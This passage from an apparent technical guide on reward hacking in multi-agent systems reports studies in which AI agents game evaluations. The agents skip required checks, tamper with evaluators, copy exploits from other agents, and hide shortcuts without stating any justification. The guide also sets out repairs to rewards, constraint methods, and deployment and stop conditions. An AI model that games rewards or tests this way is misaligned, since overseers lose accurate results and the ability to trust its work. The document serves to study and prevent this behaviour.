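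Researchers can calculate a nearly optimal reference only for small systems, and it is unclear how large the losses are in bigger ones. A pilot with three or four constituent systems can still show whether redundancy is causing trouble before the designer changes the reward.

### Predicting when hacking will start

Varying every training setting in a pilot soon becomes expensive. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to use a few small runs to predict the onset of reward hacking in other runs. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks. They collected 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems in domains with known loopholes.

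The hacking rate before training poorly predicted the time of onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach onset, and the same model could reach it at very different times under different training settings. Onset times also varied between runs with identical settings, so Deng and colleagues predicted a range of times instead of a single step.

SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, works out which ones training would reinforce, and updates the probabilities for every problem. In simplified form, the update is

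$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of attempts and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns both from real runs.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings. SimHack's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict another five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much onset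 varies between seeds.

One of the eight combinations had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because hacking never reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that combination, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method starts to save computation after about three candidate settings.

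Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a curriculum, the order in which the model saw the problems. They picked four promising curricula from the simulations and tested them in real training. On average, hacking onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the share of honest, correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. These curricula delayed hacking but left the loophole in place, so the designer would still need to stop training in time or repair the domain.

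Training on easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. This may be because it leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Sampling more attempts per problem also tended to make hacking start earlier. If one attempt in 200 is a hack, 16 attempts have about an 8% chance of including one, and 64 attempts have about a 27% chance.

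Deng and colleagues tested SimHack only on language models that wrote code, with loopholes they already knew how to detect. They didn't test it on physical systems such as aircraft or power grids. SimHack also needs a label for each attempt, so it can estimate when agents will adopt a known hack but can't reveal an unknown one. A fleet designer could try the same approach with flight scenarios instead of programming problems, but would have to check its predictions against real training runs.

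### When the constituents are language-model agents

Some constituent systems may use a language model trained by another company, so the owner can't watch hacking develop during training. The owner has to use the pilot to measure how the finished agent behaves. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as processing data and investigating logs. Every job had an honest solution, but the agents could also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or interfering with the evaluation.

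The clearest comparison is between two related models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four types of job. However, all of the later training differed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

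Capability alone doesn't explain how often models take shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the jobs and took no shortcuts on the standard versions, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and took shortcuts in 11.8% of cases. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the evaluation, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results are encouraging for designers who can't retrain an owner's agent but control the systems it connects to.

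A pilot has to be as difficult as the real mission. On harder versions of the jobs with the same shortcuts available, no model took shortcuts less often, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.2%. That increase isn't significant alone, but the pattern across all the models is. Shortcuts also became much more common once a chain of tasks reached five steps, the first point at which agents couldn't check their own work. Reading the agents' reasoning would have missed some shortcuts, because 28% of the episodes with shortcuts contained no explicit justification.

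### How hacking can spread between agents

Testing each agent separately may also understate the risk, because agents can pick up exploits from one another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce two small models that exploited a flawed evaluator. They then gave examples of those models' work to agents built on 14 other models, without retraining the agents.

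Susceptibility varied widely between models. With three examples from one of the hacking models, 69% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's submissions were hacks, compared with 0.8% of GPT-5.5's. But a low rate on first attempts can be misleading. GPT-5.5 hacked in 14.5% of cases when its first attempt failed and it could revise its work using the evaluator's feedback.

Exploits also spread through shared memory and written plans. When one of the hacking models acted as the planner, every model tested as a coder produced some hacks. When the planner was a model that didn't hack, the coders produced almost none.

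Hu and colleagues estimate whether a rare exploit will spread with a propagation factor, similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier submissions that an agent sees, $\theta_1$ is the probability that it hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and $u_0$ is the probability that it passes when none of them is a hack. The exploit dies out if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and has a 6% chance of copying a single hack. If it passes 60% of tasks when it sees no hacks, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5. On harder tasks, where it passes only 20%, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.5 because fewer honest solutions dilute the hacks.

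The formula assumes that hacks are rare at first and that each agent draws its examples at random. The experiments broadly agreed with it. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks, hacking persisted in several groups after the original hacking agent had left. In one group it grew, as the copied code gained more persuasive comments justifying the exploit.

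A coordinator can also give more work to an agent that hacks. Several coordinating agents chose a hacking model more often than a clean version of the same model because they could see how often it passed the flawed evaluator. A fleet coordinator that assigns fires by past reward might make the same mistake. The pilot should therefore include the shared memory, plans and task assignment that the real system will use. The designer can introduce one agent that uses a known, harmless exploit, remove it after a few rounds and measure whether the others keep using the exploit.

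## Repairing a loophole and deciding whether to train or deploy

When a check or pilot run exposes a loophole, the designer needs to know its cause before choosing a repair. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two causes. The designer should usually revise the reward if agents score well through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but nobody wanted, and change the domain if they exploit a bug or a missing restriction. The two causes overlap because the reward and the domain together define the task.

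### Choosing a repair

In the earlier wildfire example, an aircraft earned 60 points by keeping a fire going and 12 by putting it out. A designer could respond in five ways:

| Repair | In the wildfire example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the measurement | Pay for the fall in burning area and deduct points when ground reignites | The reward counts the wrong thing, or agents can alter the count |
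| Change the domain | Stop soaked ground from reigniting | The exploit is impossible in the real system, or the owners can make it impossible there |
| Add a constraint | Allow at most 50 burned hectares | The owners can state a firm limit and measure it reliably |
| Change who receives the reward | Replace points per drop with difference rewards based on the area burned | The system-level measure is sound, but the individual rewards aren't |
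| Stay near a trusted policy | Penalise departures from the crews' usual tactics | An acceptable policy exists, and nobody knows how to correct the reward fully |

Correcting the measurement is usually the best choice because it removes the reason for the bad behaviour. Changing the domain is riskier. If real ground can reignite, an aircraft trained over fireproof ground in the simulator won't learn to watch for embers.

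A constraint needs a penalty that is strong enough to enforce it. One method adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the measured quantity, $\varepsilon$ is its limit and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while $c$ is above the limit and falls while it is below. *IR³* (2026) proposes this kind of adjustment for language models, alongside a simpler version with a fixed penalty. In the wildfire example, keeping the fire going burns 300 hectares and putting it out burns 40, so the weight has to reach about 0.19 points per hectare before putting it out gives the higher reward.

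*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

### Why a penalty for the exploit often moves the problem

The quickest repair is to penalise the behaviour the designer saw. Suppose an aircraft now loses a point whenever it drops water on a patch it has already doused. Two aircraft can avoid the penalty by swapping patches, and the fire keeps burning. The penalty blocks one way of collecting the reward, but the aircraft still receive it for dropping water on burning ground.

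Similarly, Dharna and colleagues report that after researchers stopped agents in the StarCraft challenge from earning points by repeatedly recovering shields, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated repairs in 72 simulated sets of regulations. Each time a language model found a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it, and plans that broke the rule earned no reward. The model then found subtler loopholes, and repeated repairs did not end the cycle. In the 32 cases based on real regulations, it found about 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed, without being told to look for any. However, training gave extra reward to plans that beat the best score so far, which pushed the model to keep searching, so ordinary training may produce new exploits more slowly.

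Testing only the original exploit can make a repair look better than it is. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), researchers repaired flaws in benchmarks for AI agents, and the original exploits almost disappeared. But when they searched again for any exploit, only four of the repairs had cut the rate of hacking by more than half. Three rounds of repair and renewed search then removed most of the hacking from four benchmarks, all of which strongly isolated the agent from the scoring system and always scored the same output the same way. If the basic design is weak, it may need rebuilding rather than more patches.

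Penalties can work when the designer can detect the exploit exactly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could cheat only by editing certain files, so a file comparison caught every case. Penalising those edits reduced hacking without hurting performance on the real task. On two other sets of programming problems, stronger penalties reduced the hacking rate from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Few exploits in a fleet or power grid will be this easy to detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that discarding flagged samples didn't always stop hacking and that such measures can't replace careful environment design.

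Even a correct repair can expose another bad incentive, as removing the discount from the firefighting reward did. After every repair, the designer should recalculate the hand-worked missions, rerun all the old exploit scripts, test for deviations by groups of agents and make new pilot runs. The first two take little time, so it makes sense to do them before any more training.

### Repairing a reward with human feedback

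People can often say which of two missions went better even when they can't say which term of the reward is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgements to correct a *proxy*, meaning a training reward that stands in for what people actually want. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

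$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare its missions with those of a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic. A neural network then adjusts $g$ so that the corrected rewards agree better with the comparisons.

Suppose people prefer the aircraft that puts the fire out, with 12 points, to the one that keeps it going, with 60. The method could agree with them by raising the first total or lowering the second. It favours lowering the second, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous to bad behaviour. It does this by minimising

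$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{avg}}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{avg}}\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\bigr]$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction over a mission $\tau$. The first term measures disagreement with people's judgements. The second discourages changes to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, such as putting the fire out and wandering about. The third discourages changes to the better mission in a pair that the original reward ranked wrongly. Both weights shrink over time, so the method can still raise rewards that were too low.

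If 50 of the 60 drops land on reignited ground and $g$ subtracts a point for each, the total for keeping the fire going falls to 10. The method's estimated probability that people prefer the other mission then rises from almost zero to 0.88. This correction requires the state to record which ground has burned before, because $g$ depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers a version of their method that deliberately explores when it is uncertain. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, this version's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks. The second covers the simpler version they tested. Once its policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the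 true reward.

The second guarantee assumes that people make no errors, judge each mission by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, and compare every possible pair of missions from the two policies. It doesn't ensure that the policy will ever stop changing, and it has little value if the reference policy is poor.

The experiments used four simulated tasks with known loopholes:

| Task | Steps per episode | Flaw in the proxy |
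|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 192 | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | 5,760 | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health |
| Controlling cars that join a motorway | 300 | Rewards average speed |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 100 | Counts dry plants as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler |

The researchers scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1. The repaired rewards led to average scores above 0 in all four tasks over three training runs. After only two updates, the method did much better than every alternative in three tasks and matched ordinary learning from human preferences in the motorway task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. Removing the two extra terms from the formula made learning less stable and lowered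 the scores.

These results are promising, but a computer generated the "human" judgements from the true reward, with some random errors. Real owners may disagree about which mission was better, and a single learned correction wouldn't resolve their disagreement. In the insulin task, performance also fell when the researchers trained on the repaired reward for much longer, so pilot runs with a repaired reward need to be long enough to reveal a late decline.

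### Staying near a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and limit how far training can move from a *base policy*, one that people already accept. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, since hardly anyone parks on a slip road.

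They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', under which almost every imperfect reward is hackable.

The main theorem limits how badly the new policy $\pi$ can do. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be its gains over the base policy in each reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

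$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. It is 0 if they divide it identically. If the new policy spends 20% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%, $\chi^2$ is at least 3.6. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

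Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With $\chi^2 = 9$, the bound falls to −0.375, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Limiting changes to individual actions, as developers usually do with language models, can be too weak for longer tasks. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. These are the median true rewards from five runs in four of the tasks (higher is better):

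| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The limit on states and actions prevented hacking in all four tasks. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the motorway and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Staying near a mediocre policy is safe but can rule out much better ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their method of repairing the reward worked better than this kind of limit when the reference policy was poor.

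The table shows the best penalty strength for each type of limit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that designers can't use the true reward to choose that strength when they don't know the true reward. It also found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered some situations that the base policy never visited, because the network that estimates the difference between the policies was poorly trained. Training that network for longer helped. The paper's own method optimizes for the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, but the designer still has to guess the correlation.

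Small departures also compound in a system of systems. If ten agents act independently and each departs from its trusted policy by $\chi^2 = 0.2$, the $\chi^2$ for their joint action is $1.2^{10} - 1$, or about 5.2. Each owner could reasonably regard their agent's change as minor while the fleet moves well outside familiar behaviour. The designer should therefore measure the departure for the whole fleet.

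### What to record and who should sign

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document called a *reward report*, which designers start before training and keep updating after deployment. It names the developer and sets out the system's goals, performance measures and likely failures. It lists the people and agencies affected and how they can seek redress. It also covers the reward and measurements, the test results, and the events that should trigger an update. Designers should include the rewards they considered and rejected, so that a later engineer does not unknowingly restore one that failed.

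The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) has entries for the system's owner and the organisation that completed the report, which may be different. Its changelog lists each update with its date and reason. For a system of systems, the log should also identify the version of every constituent system that the designer tested.

A 2016 blackout in South Australia shows why designers should record their assumptions about other owners. Gilbert and colleagues describe how extreme weather and falling wind-farm output reduced the state's supply, and the grid automatically drew more power from neighbouring Victoria. The extra flow overloaded the link between the states and cut South Australia off. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the crisis largely to market participants not behaving as the system's designers had assumed. An agent trained on the same assumptions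 could make the same mistake, although no learning agent caused this blackout.

The signatories also have to understand what they are approving. In a RAND assessment of broad military uses of reinforcement learning, Bunch and colleagues warn that the US Department of Defense lacks specialists in the field and struggles to keep them. They also expect people to distrust systems that manage processes too large for a person to evaluate. They recommend that the department learn where reinforcement learning has an advantage over existing technology before relying on it. The file should therefore include a comparison with the current method, and the signatories should have the option not to train an agent.

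At a 2025 workshop sponsored by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) and the US Army, one presentation described the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process, which tests trained agents under disturbances such as sensor failures. Statistical tests identify the conditions in which an agent stops working safely, and engineers use the failures to retrain it and set limits on its use. The process is a step towards a qualification standard, but SERC's report on the workshop gives no pass mark, so owners have to agree on one.

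Who should sign depends on who has authority. In a directed system, the central manager can approve the whole system. An acknowledged system also needs the agreement of each owner whose system will change. In a collaborative system, every participating owner should sign. Nobody can approve a virtual system as a whole, so each owner can answer only for its own agent. In every case, it makes sense for someone who didn't design the reward and can refuse approval to sign too.

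### Conditions for each decision

The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, not established standards. The owners should agree on the exact figures before they see any results.

Start the full training run only if:

- The existing method or a simpler one falls short of what the owners need.
- The owners have signed the held-out metric, its passing score and any hard limits.
- The current reward ranks the hand-worked missions and the scripts correctly, and no known exploit earns more than competent behaviour.
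- No agent or tested group of agents gains by departing from the intended behaviour.
- At least ten pilot runs with different seeds show no hacking, including some with larger networks. Monitoring still has to continue, because clean pilot runs can miss a loophole.
- A named person has the authority and the means to stop the run.

Stop the run if:

- The training reward rises while the held-out metric falls at two checkpoints in a row, by more than the usual variation between seeds.
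- Someone confirms a new exploit by replaying it, even if it is rare.
- Agents break a hard limit more often than the owners agreed to tolerate.
- An owner changes a system in a way that makes the simulator wrong.

After repairing the fault, the designer should restart training from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared, because an agent that has already hacked its reward can quickly start doing so again.

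Deploy only if:

- The agents pass on the reserved scenarios, and no owner does worse than it agreed to accept.
- Those scenarios match the conditions of use, because good results in one place may not carry over to another, as the firefighting study found.
- The agents stay within the hard limits when sensors fail, messages arrive late or a constituent system drops out.
- A separate safety monitor can override the agents. SERC describes live drone trials in which such a monitor predicted and prevented violations, such as flying outside the permitted area.
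- Operators have practised switching to a fallback that works without the agents.
- Everyone whose approval is required has signed the reward report for this exact version.

A sensible deployment starts on a small part of the mission, with people approving the agents' decisions, and expands only after the agents pass the held-out metric there too.

After deployment, the checks to repeat depend on what changed:

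| Event | What to recheck before relying on the agents again |
|---|---|
| A system joins | Its reward, its effect on shared resources, every pair that includes it, and all the old exploit scripts |
| A system leaves | Hard limits and fallbacks without it, the load on the remaining systems, and any reward or default action that referred to it |
| An owner changes a system's hardware, software or reward | The simulator's model of that system, the exploit scripts and the tests for deviations, followed by a new pilot run if behaviour changes |
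| An agent keeps learning after deployment | The held-out metric and hard limits continuously, with automatic fallback if either fails |
| Nobody reports a change | The held-out metric and a sample of missions at fixed intervals |

When a twenty-first agent joins a fleet of 20, it creates 20 new pairs. If each agent has ten actions, the designer has 2,000 new joint actions to try from each starting state, rather than the 21,000 across all pairs. The designer still needs to rerun the old exploit scripts on the whole fleet, because a new agent can make an existing exploit profitable. In collaborative and virtual systems, owners may not announce their changes, so the designer may first learn of them from the checks run at fixed intervals.
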